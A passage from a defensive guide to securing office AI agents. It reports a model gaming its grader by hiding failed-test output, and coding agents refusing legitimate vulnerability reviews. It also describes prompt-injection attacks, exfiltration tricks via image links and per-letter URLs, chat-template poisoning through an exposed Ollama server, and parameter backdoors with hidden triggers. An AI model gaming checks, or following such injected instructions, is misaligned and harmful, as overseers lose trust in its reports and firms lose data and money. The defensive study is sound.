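AlignmentCheck may also miss near-target attacks, such as the payment changed from 50 to 51, because the altered action still looks like the task. Ordinary code is better at catching these attacks. The harness can compare the amount and account number in a planned payment with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and stop the task if they differ.

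### Five defences compared

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences that an operator can add without retraining the model. The agents did command-line jobs, such as fixing bugs and organising files, with injections placed in files and program output. The study tested the defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially easy to hijack. The undefended rate below is therefore 58.2%, compared with an average of 19.6% for 19 models on the full benchmark.

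| Defence | How it works | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions | Puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats this after every tool result | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Marks where each tool result begins and ends, and warns the model not to obey it | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Has a model restate each tool result as neutral facts | 41.9% |
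| Qwen Guard | A safety classifier replaces suspicious tool results with a placeholder | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with a different classifier | 44.0% |

Hardened instructions did best on average and added almost no overhead, but their effect varied by model. They cut the attack success rate by 68.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and brought it down to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Rewriting made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B slightly easier to hijack.

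The effect on completed work varied even more. With hardened instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 8.6 points more, presumably because injections no longer diverted them from the tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. With delimiters, Gemma completed 18.3 points fewer and GPT-4o-mini 3.6 points fewer. A sensible-looking warning could make an office assistant running on Gemma noticeably worse at its job, so the operator should measure performance on ordinary tasks before and after each change.

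The two guard models did poorly, probably because their developers built them to catch harmful requests in chats rather than instructions hidden in files. PromptGuard 2 has a different purpose, so the two models' results are weak evidence of how well it works. The comparison is also uneven because the team ran the first three defences on only seven of the tasks for four of the five models. No attacker revised the injections to get around a defence. Such revisions would probably weaken hardened instructions most, because that defence only adds text about how the model should behave.

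Nguyen and colleagues also tried two systems that check each command against rules derived from the user's task. Neither measurably reduced hijackings, and one, Progent, cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the team measured this. The team had adapted both systems to free-form shell commands, which are hard to write rules for. Rules are easier to write for an office assistant with a few well-defined tools. Training the model itself worked better. Meta-SecAlign's extra training cut the hijacking rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 29.6% to 7.8%.

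A single small language model is a poor choice for checking the actions of an agent that can send money or files. The main judge in *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini, read a full record of each task and decided whether an injection had influenced the agent. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 hijackings they had found. A majority vote of three models from different companies caught about 95%. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so both the single judge and the vote would do better on typical ones.

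### The log, the alerts and the person who answers

The firm can later find what the classifiers missed only if it has kept a log. For each step, the log should contain the user's request, the source of every text the model received, the exact tool call with its arguments, whether the harness allowed it, and the result. It should also record the model's version and any classifier scores. The harness and tools should write the log themselves, because a hijacked agent's account of its work may leave out the attacker's task. In the public competition, models often concealed the harmful action from the user.

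The agent must be able to add to the log but not change or delete it, so the log belongs on a separate machine under a different account. The log will contain client emails and documents, so it needs the same access limits and deletion dates as the originals.

A monitor that reads only the latest part of a transcript can miss earlier failures. During internal use, Anthropic saw Opus 4.8 get around a model that was grading its work. The grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and kept finding failed tests. Opus concluded that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. No attacker was involved, but one could use prompt injection to make an agent do the same. Checking each tool call before the harness runs it avoids this problem.

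Alerts let a firm respond in time to what the log records. Most useful alerts are simple rules based on what the firm knows about its own business.

| Event | What it may mean | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details in a draft differ from the supplier's record | Payment fraud | Hold the message |
| The assistant sends a file to an address the firm has never used | Data theft | Hold the message |
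| The action check finds a tool call unrelated to the request | A hijacking in progress | Pause the task |
| The classifier flags several items from one sender | An attacker revising an injection | Quarantine the sender's mail |
| The egress proxy refuses a connection | Data theft, or a badly configured tool | Pause the task |
| Log entries or classifier scores stop arriving | The monitoring has failed | Stop the agent |

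The harness should carry out these responses automatically, since an agent can send a stolen file long before anyone reads an alert. A named person should then decide what to do and have the authority to switch the assistant off, with a deputy to cover holidays. That person needs to find out what the agent read, which other tasks used the same email or page, and whether any data left the firm. If nobody can answer alerts at night, the assistant should not send mail or change files then.

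### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's input classifier screens 10,000 items a day, one of which is malicious. The classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. On an average day it produces 0.95 true alerts and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so less than 1% of its alerts are real. Reviewing the false alerts at three minutes each would take five hours a day.

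Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching a larger share of attacks. In the example, raising detection from 95% to 99% still leaves about 100 false alerts for each true one, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about ten, or half an hour's work. Anthropic similarly favored fewer false alarms when it updated its safeguards for Opus 4.6. The updated version raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic, but the share of browser attacks that succeeded with reasoning off rose from 0.03% to 0.08%. The same reduction in the example would leave about seven false alarms a day.

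The firm can also require a second sign of an attack before it interrupts anyone. If the classifier flags an email but the assistant only summarises it, the flag can go into the log. If the assistant then tries to send something outside the firm, the person gets an alert. If that happens with 2% of the harmless flagged items, the 100 false alerts would fall to two. However, attacks that only distort a summary would raise no alert.

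A small office that handles 200 items a day would, at the same rates, get two false alerts a day and one attack about every 50 days. The person on duty would dismiss roughly a hundred harmless alerts between real ones and might stop reading them properly. Planting a harmless test injection every few weeks shows whether the classifier still detects it, the alert still arrives and the person still responds.

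### When safeguards refuse security work

Some defenders complain that providers' misuse safeguards block legitimate work. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking two coding agents to look for vulnerabilities in OpenWorker, an open-source agent that his team had released. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue. Claude Code flagged the request and proposed switching from Fable 5 to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng adds that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also used GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI.

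Ng was promoting an open-source product and does not report what the review found, so his account doesn't show that the open-weight models did the job well. Providers also can't easily tell whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from its owner or a thief, because the requests look much the same. But the refusals matter to a firm under attack, which may urgently need a model to read malware or trace an intruder's steps.

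Anthropic's published figures don't show how common such refusals are. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, helped with 98.4% of benign and dual-use security requests in Claude Code. Anthropic ran that test without the extra classifiers it uses in production, and Ng's team seems to have triggered one of them. In the Gray Swan benchmark, which did include those classifiers, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8. Those runs contained attacks, so ordinary programming should trigger the classifiers less often.

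Refusals will be rare for a staff assistant that handles invoices and contracts, though a forwarded phishing email or a report about malware could trigger one. The log should record which model answered, if the provider reports it. A firm that relies on an API for its daily work can keep an open-weight model for security incidents, and should test it on a sample case beforehand.

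## Keeping the model, its server and its files patched

An API provider handles most security fixes for its customers, but a firm that runs a local model has to fix the model, its server and its files itself. The server is ordinary software with its own security flaws, and the files the firm downloads can contain more than the model's parameters.

### Repairing a model's behaviour

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July shows how fast a provider can act and how that can disrupt its customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return to Anthropic's own platform but gave no date for customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

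The weakness behind the suspension may not have justified such a long outage. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report. The classifier Anthropic added before restoring the model also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to the older Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested a coding agent on Fable 5 in early June therefore got a somewhat different service in July without changing anything.

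Operators of open-weight models have to wait for the developer's next version and then install it. The table compares the Fable 5 fix with two recent successors to open-weight models.

| Change | Starting point | Available | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier for Fable 5 | US order on 12 June | 1 July | Anthropic, for everyone |
| Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights released in July | Weights promised by 4 November | Each operator |
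| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Released in June | By September | Each operator |

Anthropic's fix took less than three weeks, while the open-weight successors took roughly three months. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic added a filter, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai released new models. An operator can also put a filter in front of a local model within days. But a successor model may be too large for the operator's hardware. Operators also take time to install a successor after its release, and nobody appears to have measured how long they usually take.

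### New versions can be worse

Upgrading to a newer model can leave a customer more exposed to jailbreaks. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested ten OpenAI models with a jailbreak that disguises a forbidden request as a pattern to complete. All 175 attempts on each of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 failed, but some on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. Their employer, Adversa AI, reported success rates in its first tests of 0% for GPT-5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, and called the change a safety regression.

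A later test by the same company, Adversa AI, complicates that conclusion. The results, published in May 2026, covered 100 model configurations. GPT-5.4 resisted all 250 attempts with minimal reasoning and all but one of 250 with high reasoning. GPT-5 resisted every attempt at its default setting but failed to resist 32.5% with minimal reasoning. The two tests may have used different prompts or settings, or OpenAI may have changed something in between. A customer can't tell which, because OpenAI controls both the model and the filters around it.

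The May results show that replacing an open-weight model is just as unpredictable. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that worked.

| Developer and setting | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google, no reasoning | Gemma 3 27B: 96.8% | Gemma 4 26B: 3.2% |
| Moonshot, with reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking: 20.0% | Kimi K2.6: 4.0% |
| Meta, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B: 2.0% | Llama 4 Scout: 62.0% |

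A firm that stayed on Gemma 3 would still have a model that the jailbreak defeats almost every time, although a much more resistant model of similar size is available. A firm that moved from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Scout would be far more exposed to the jailbreak. The developer's name and a higher version number are therefore poor grounds for an upgrade. These figures are for a jailbreak, so they don't show how easily an email could hijack the models.

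### Pinning a version

Pinning means fixing the exact version that an agent uses, so that it changes only when the operator decides. For a local model, the operator has to record the model's name and also the quantised file, the chat template, the model server's version and the reasoning setting, since changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour even if the original parameters stay the same.

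API customers can often pin a model too, by requesting a dated version. Unlike with a pinned local model, though, the provider may still change the classifiers around that version or change the model that answers when a classifier blocks a request, and it can eventually retire the version.

A firm that depends on an API can prepare for an outage or suspension by keeping a second model ready, either from another provider or on its own hardware. The second model needs the same tests as the main one before the firm relies on it. A replacement chosen in a hurry after a suspension may be easier to hijack, and it would have access to the same inbox and files.

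Pinning a version keeps its flaws as well as its good behaviour. Pinning the model makes sense if the operator regularly reviews whether to replace it, but staying on an old version of the model server is much harder to justify.

### How a web page could alter a local model

CVE-2026-65105, a publicly catalogued software flaw, shows how weak server settings can undo the benefits of a local model. It affected NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. NemoClaw confines the agent to a sandbox that restricts its access to files, programs and the network, and it can set up Ollama, a model server, to run the model on the same machine. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that a single visit to a malicious web page could give an outsider control of that Ollama server.

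By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on its own machine. NemoClaw's sandbox runs in a container that can't connect that way, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network interface. Because Ollama has no login, any device on the same network could then use it.

The change also disabled Ollama's check of the hostname in each request, which normally stops a web page open in a browser from sending it commands. Ollama skips this check when it accepts connections from other machines. Its other check didn't stop DNS rebinding, an old technique in which a website's name starts pointing to a different address during a visit. Users had little reason to suspect any of this, because the installer displayed a message that Ollama was running on "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself.

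With control of Ollama, the researchers added a sentence to the model's chat template, which the server uses to assemble the text that the model reads. The server then attached that sentence to the system instructions in every conversation. Starting a new chat didn't remove it, and the model's name and size looked the same. The researchers had earlier planted a hidden system prompt in the model's settings, but that failed because the agent sends its own.

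An injection in an email usually affects one task, but an altered template affects every task. The alteration isn't visible to the agent or to a classifier that scans incoming email. The sandbox helps little, because a model with an altered template can still use every tool the agent is allowed to use. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck: "Local describes where the model runs. Private describes who can reach it."

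### The official record and the fix

NVIDIA confirmed the flaw on 25 August. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that the company classified it as missing authentication and rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) also lists NemoClaw among the affected products.

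The official record understates what an attacker could do. *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (stack.watch, 2026), which reproduces the US National Vulnerability Database entry, mentions leaked information and loss of service but rates the effect on integrity as "none". Integrity covers unauthorised changes to data, which the researchers demonstrated. With a high integrity impact, the standard formula would give a severity score of 8.8. An administrator who relied on the record might install the update and never check whether someone had already altered the template.

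Accounts also differ on which version is safe. NVIDIA lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected, yet it names a change associated with 0.0.25 as the fix. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, but that Windows users had received only a warning (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August. An operator should install a version later than 0.0.35 and check directly which addresses Ollama answers on.

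On macOS and ordinary Linux machines, the fix restores Ollama's default of accepting connections only from its own machine, according to NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*. A small proxy forwards requests to Ollama only if they carry a random token, except for a health check that lists the installed models. The sandbox software adds the token after a request leaves the agent, so a hijacked agent can't read the token. An earlier version of the guide told Linux users to open Ollama on every interface. The proxy doesn't cover setups that use the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and NemoClaw still opens Ollama on every interface when it runs on the Windows side.

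NVIDIA later applied the same approach to vLLM, another model server. Its *Choose a Local Inference Server* describes a managed version of vLLM that requires a key and listens only on the machine's own address and a private link to the containers.

Anyone following NemoClaw's development could have learned of the exposure almost five months before the advisory. On 31 March, *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (fdzdev, 2026) proposed closing Ollama to the network and named DNS rebinding as one of the risks. A reviewer worried that this would cut off containers on Linux, so fdzdev limited the change to macOS. A rewrite of the codebase then delayed it. On 15 April, *fix(security): add authenticated reverse proxy for local Ollama* (prekshivyas, 2026) proposed the design that NVIDIA's guide now describes.

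### Other flaws in model servers

The weakness in NemoClaw's setup had a precedent in Ollama itself. *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024) describes a DNS rebinding flaw that Ollama had fixed in March 2024 by adding the hostname check. Widely used servers have since had other serious flaws.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Read the server's memory | Version 0.17.1, 25 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
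| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | Exhaust the server's memory | Version 0.25.0 | By 26 October 2026 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Crash the server or run code on it | Build b12658, 24 November 2026 | 26 November 2026 |

None of these attacks required a password. The Ollama flaw may be the most troubling for an office, because the server's memory can hold other people's work. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* lists API keys, system prompts and users' conversations among the data that could leak. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity of 9.1 and likely affects more than 300,000 servers.

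Ollama's users could install a fix for one security flaw more than two months before the flaw was listed in the CVE catalogue. According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the researcher Dor Attias reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The next day, Attias warned Ollama that operators would remain exposed if it didn't label the release as a security update. The organisation that runs the catalogue did not answer two requests for an entry, and another body published one on 1 May. Firms that waited for a security notice before updating therefore stayed vulnerable for 65 days longer than firms that installed every release promptly.

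An automatic updater can itself be insecure. In May, NewMaxx (2026) reported in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that Ollama's Windows updater had unpatched flaws, and advised users to turn it off. With the updater off, an administrator has to download and install each release by hand.

The vLLM flaw can stop an assistant from working. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that it affected every version from 0.10.2 to 0.24 and involved support for one family of image-reading models. The llama.cpp flaw is more dangerous but easier to avoid. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that it is in an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. An office with a single graphics card doesn't need this component and can leave it off. Faisal gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, while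 ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives it 9.3 on a newer version of the scale. ThreatRoundup also found no public exploit code.

A provider's servers also have flaws, and its customers may never hear of them. But the provider employs people to find and fix these flaws, while a small firm often has nobody assigned to this work.

### Servers left open to the internet

Outsiders can use many model servers without exploiting any flaw. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 Ollama servers open to the internet in a scan on 10 November 2026. Of these, 4,209 (54.8%) showed signs of access by outsiders. Germany had the most open servers, with 1,306, followed by China and the United States.

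Rapid7 found these signs in the list of models that each server offered. On 3,091 servers, the list included odd names that looked like markers, some containing the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address. Outsiders may have used a larger share of the servers than these signs show, because sending prompts adds nothing to the list, and neither does altering a template while keeping the model's name.

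Other counts are much larger. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with the scanning company Censys that recorded more than 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days. A long scan counts every address that was open at any point, so it will find far more than a scan on a single day. The lower November figure therefore doesn't show that operators have become more careful.

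Criminals have a financial reason to look for these servers. Sysdig describes an attacker who found an exposed Ollama server and used it to power a hacking tool. The tool needed hundreds of model calls, which an open server provides without limit or charge. The immediate effects on the server's owner are a higher electricity bill and a slower assistant, but the same access also lets a stranger delete or replace the firm's models.

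An administrator can check for exposure in a few minutes by trying to reach the model server from a phone on a mobile connection and from the office's guest Wi-Fi. Both attempts should fail. If either succeeds, the administrator should disconnect the server, restore the models from a trusted copy and replace any passwords or API keys stored on the machine, as well as updating the software.

### What a model file can contain

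A downloaded model is often a folder containing the parameters, settings, a chat template, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and sometimes program code. GGUF, the format that Ollama and llama.cpp use, packs most of this into one file.

Some older models store their parameters in pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects. An attacker can add instructions that run a program as soon as the server loads the file. The safetensors format avoids this because it stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, with nothing to execute. An operator should refuse pickle files and any model that requires the server to run code included in the model's download.

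A file without program code can still exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. In the Ollama memory leak, the attacker used a specially made GGUF file. SGLang, another model server, reads a chat template from the GGUF file and uses it to format conversations, as infosecge explains. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5760* reports that one of SGLang's functions processed these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the server. Updating the server therefore helps defend against malicious files.

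A template can also do harm without running any code. Someone who republishes a popular model could add an instruction to its template to recommend a certain supplier. The effect would be the same as in the NemoClaw demonstration, except that the firm would have installed the altered template itself.

Backdoors are the hardest problem because they are in the model's parameters. An attacker trains the model to behave normally except when a certain trigger appears. For example, an invoice assistant might flag every change of bank details unless the email contains a particular phrase. Reading the model file would not reveal the backdoor, and ordinary tests would miss it.

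Guessing the trigger is impractical. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possibilities (10,000³), and trying a million a day would take about 2,700 years. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since the training examples are unlikely to include the trigger. An API model could also have a backdoor, and its customers would be even less likely to find it. But they only have to trust the model's maker and host, while a firm that downloads a model must also trust whoever repackaged it.

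### What file checks can catch

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one. If the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, nobody tampered with the file on its way to the firm, but the original could still be unsafe.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only safetensors for the parameters | Programs hidden in the parameter file | Altered templates, code in other files, backdoors |
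| Scan the files | Known dangerous code and suspicious template commands | New disguises, plain-English instructions, backdoors |
| Compare hashes with the developer's | Damaged downloads and changes made after publication | Anything already in the developer's version |
| Compare the template with the developer's | Added instructions | Backdoors |
| Run ordinary tasks and known attacks | Poor quality and obvious misbehaviour | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |

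Hashes are less useful for the quantised models that most offices run. Volunteers often make these smaller copies, and a quantised copy has a different hash from the original. The firm can download the developer's own quantised version, or download the original, check it and quantise it on its own machine. If it uses a volunteer's copy, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the volunteer uploaded.

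The operator also needs to hash the template, because Ollama stores it separately from the parameters and an attack like the one on NemoClaw would leave the parameter file's hash unchanged. eSecurity Planet advises operators to keep known-good copies of templates and settings for comparison. Although the agent can't see the template, an administrator can display it with a single command.

### A maintenance schedule

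A small office could start with the schedule below. The administrator looks after the machines, and the owner is responsible for the assistant's work. In a very small firm, one person may do both.

| What to check | How often | Who | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases and security notices for the model server, harness and tools | Weekly | Administrator | Install new server releases within a week; isolate the server the same day if a flaw needs no login |
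| Where the model server can be reached from, and whether it asks for a login | Weekly and after every update | Administrator | Disconnect the server if an outsider could have used it |
| Model list, file hashes and chat template | Daily, by script | Administrator | Stop the assistant after any unexplained change |
| Published attacks on the pinned model | Monthly | Owner | Add a filter, remove tools or replace the model |
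| Provider's notices about filters, retention and retired versions | Weekly, if the firm uses an API | Owner | Retest the assistant or plan a move |
| Backup model and saved files | Every three months | Both | Fix whatever fails in a trial switch |
| Possible successors to the local model | Every three months | Both | Replace the model if a successor does better in the firm's own tests |

The weekly check covers every release because Ollama's February fix arrived without a security notice. Waiting a few days before installing a routine release gives other users time to discover whether it is faulty or has been tampered with. That delay is too risky when a release fixes a flaw that strangers can exploit without a password, unless the firewall already lets only the harness reach the server.

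The daily script should run on a different machine from the model server, and that machine should also store the known-good hashes. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the server could change both the template and the hash used to check it.

Some events should lead a firm to replace its model before the next quarterly review. The clearest is a published attack that works reliably on that exact model and gets past the firm's filters. Another is the model server dropping support for the model, because the firm would then have to stay on an old server version to keep using it. A new release from the developer is only a reason to test the new model, as the move from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Scout shows.

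When the firm replaces a model, it should install the new one beside the old one and run the same tests on both before switching. Keeping the old files for about a month makes it easy to go back if the new model does its ordinary work badly. If the firm replaced the old model because of a security weakness, going back restores that weakness, so the firm should stop the assistant from sending mail until a better replacement is ready.

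## Limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do

No model in the published tests resists every attack. Whichever model a firm uses, it should therefore assume that its assistant will someday follow an attacker's instructions, and decide in advance how much the assistant will be able to do when that happens.

Better filters don't remove the need to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. An attacker who can keep sending emails will eventually find one that gets through. The controls below therefore have to work even when the model does exactly what the attacker wants.

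### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if all three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta" are present: untrusted content that carries instructions to the agent, access to private data and a way to send that data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, however well the attacker words the injection. Firms often combine the three by accident when they connect tools from different makers. One tool for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three by itself, since it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

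Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because an agent can do harm without sending data out, for example by deleting a file or approving a payment. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

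A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context. Meta allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any injection from the web is still in the agent's context.

### Removing one element from the staff assistant

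The staff assistant reads strangers' email, opens the firm's files and sends mail, so it breaks the Rule of Two. The firm can fix this in three ways.

| Element removed | What changes | What the user loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail from approved senders only and doesn't browse | Help with new customers and web research | Write from a supplier's stolen account, or hide text in a counterparty's contract |
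| Private data | The assistant sees the current email but no files or older mail | Checking invoices against orders, and replies that draw on past correspondence | Send a fraudulent message from the firm's own address |
| Sending and changing | The assistant drafts, and an employee sends | Automatic replies, and anything done overnight | Distort a summary or change a detail in a draft |

For most offices, restricting the assistant's outbound communication gives up the least, because much of its value lies in reading and drafting. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also considers outbound communication the easiest element of the trifecta to restrict. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode takes this approach by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though OpenAI warns that an injection can still make an answer wrong.

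Taking away an agent's email tool may leave other ways to send data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. A hijacked agent could put an external image in the message, with stolen download links in the image's address, and the data would leave when the user opened it. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul got around this limit by building a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out its user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. A drafting assistant should therefore show its output as plain text, without remote images or clickable links.

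If employees also want web research, the firm can run it in a separate session that has no access to files or mail. The results are still untrusted text when they reach the main assistant, so that assistant must remain unable to send anything.

### Narrow tools and precise requests

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. An assistant that logs in as an employee can do anything that employee can. The firm should give it its own account and tools that each do one small job. A tool that only replies within the current email thread, with the harness filling in the recipient, can replace a general email tool, and one that fetches a single purchase order by number can replace access to the whole file store.

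The limits have to cover every tool that can reach the same data. In one demonstration, an injection told Google's coding agent Antigravity to collect cloud passwords from a file on its exclusion list. Antigravity blocked the model from opening the file, but the model identified the command line as another way to read it.

Some systems write the limits automatically. Progent, which did badly with shell commands in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, derives a list of permitted tool calls from each user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with injections that a language model revised after seeing which ones worked. On banking, Slack and travel tasks, these injections succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% without it. Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku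 4.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, completion was about ten points lower with Progent than with PromptGuard, a light input filter. On the more open-ended tasks of AgentDyn, however, completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Automatic permission rules are therefore much better suited to an assistant with a narrow job, such as handling invoices, than to one that takes open-ended requests.

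Employees can also reduce the risk by making specific requests, such as "Tell Harlow Print that we'll pay invoice 4417 on Friday" instead of "deal with this email". Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left to outside content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request named the action and every detail, 63.9% when some details had to come from a document, and 87.5% when the action itself had to come from the document. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, and on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the middle group was sometimes the most vulnerable. Fully specified requests were the safest for both of the models tested on both benchmarks.

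### Running code in isolation

An agent that can run programs needs a machine with nothing worth stealing on it. It usually runs in a container or virtual machine that holds copies of the files for one task, stores no passwords, and has no network access beyond the approved list. The harness deletes the container or virtual machine after the task.

Limiting the damage matters even with a frontier model, because agents running on one can still be hijacked. In a report from the AI Now Institute, researchers asked coding agents to check untrusted code for security problems, and instructions planted in that code made the agents run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, with models including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, when the agents could approve their own commands.

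AI Now concludes that developers can't fix the flaw within the model. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can either execute arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. That would rule out most coding agents. The demonstration supports a narrower conclusion, that such an agent shouldn't run on a machine that holds anything valuable.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. This is compatible with AI Now's very different result because Trajectory Labs used a newer version of Claude Code and attacks optimised against an older model, while AI Now needed only one exploit that worked.

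A software package's instructions might tell the agent to download files with a malicious program before running the tests. Willison doubts that any such check could stop this, because the command looks like routine setup. Isolation still limits the harm, because the program has no passwords to steal and can't connect to the attacker.

### Why approvals catch so little

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a less effective safeguard than it seems, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

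Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people working on a stranger's test project may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, neither caveat easily explains the drop over a session, and AI Now also warns that "prompt fatigue" makes human oversight unreliable.

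The firm should therefore require human approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a file to a new recipient. The harness should take the recipient, attachment and account number shown in the approval request directly from the tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a description that makes the action look innocent. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands, though some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety.

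Approval in the assistant's window is not enough protection for payments on its own. Staff should also confirm any change of bank details by calling a number already on file, just as they would without AI.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The strictest design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023) proposed doing this with two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Google DeepMind later developed the idea into a working system, CaMeL. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of little progress.

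Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check the latest invoice from Harlow Print and confirm it if the amount is right. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, sees only this request and the tool descriptions. Before anyone opens the email, it writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Harlow Print")
invoice = reader("Find the order number and amount", email)
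order   = find_order(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    reply(email, "Your invoice is approved.")
```

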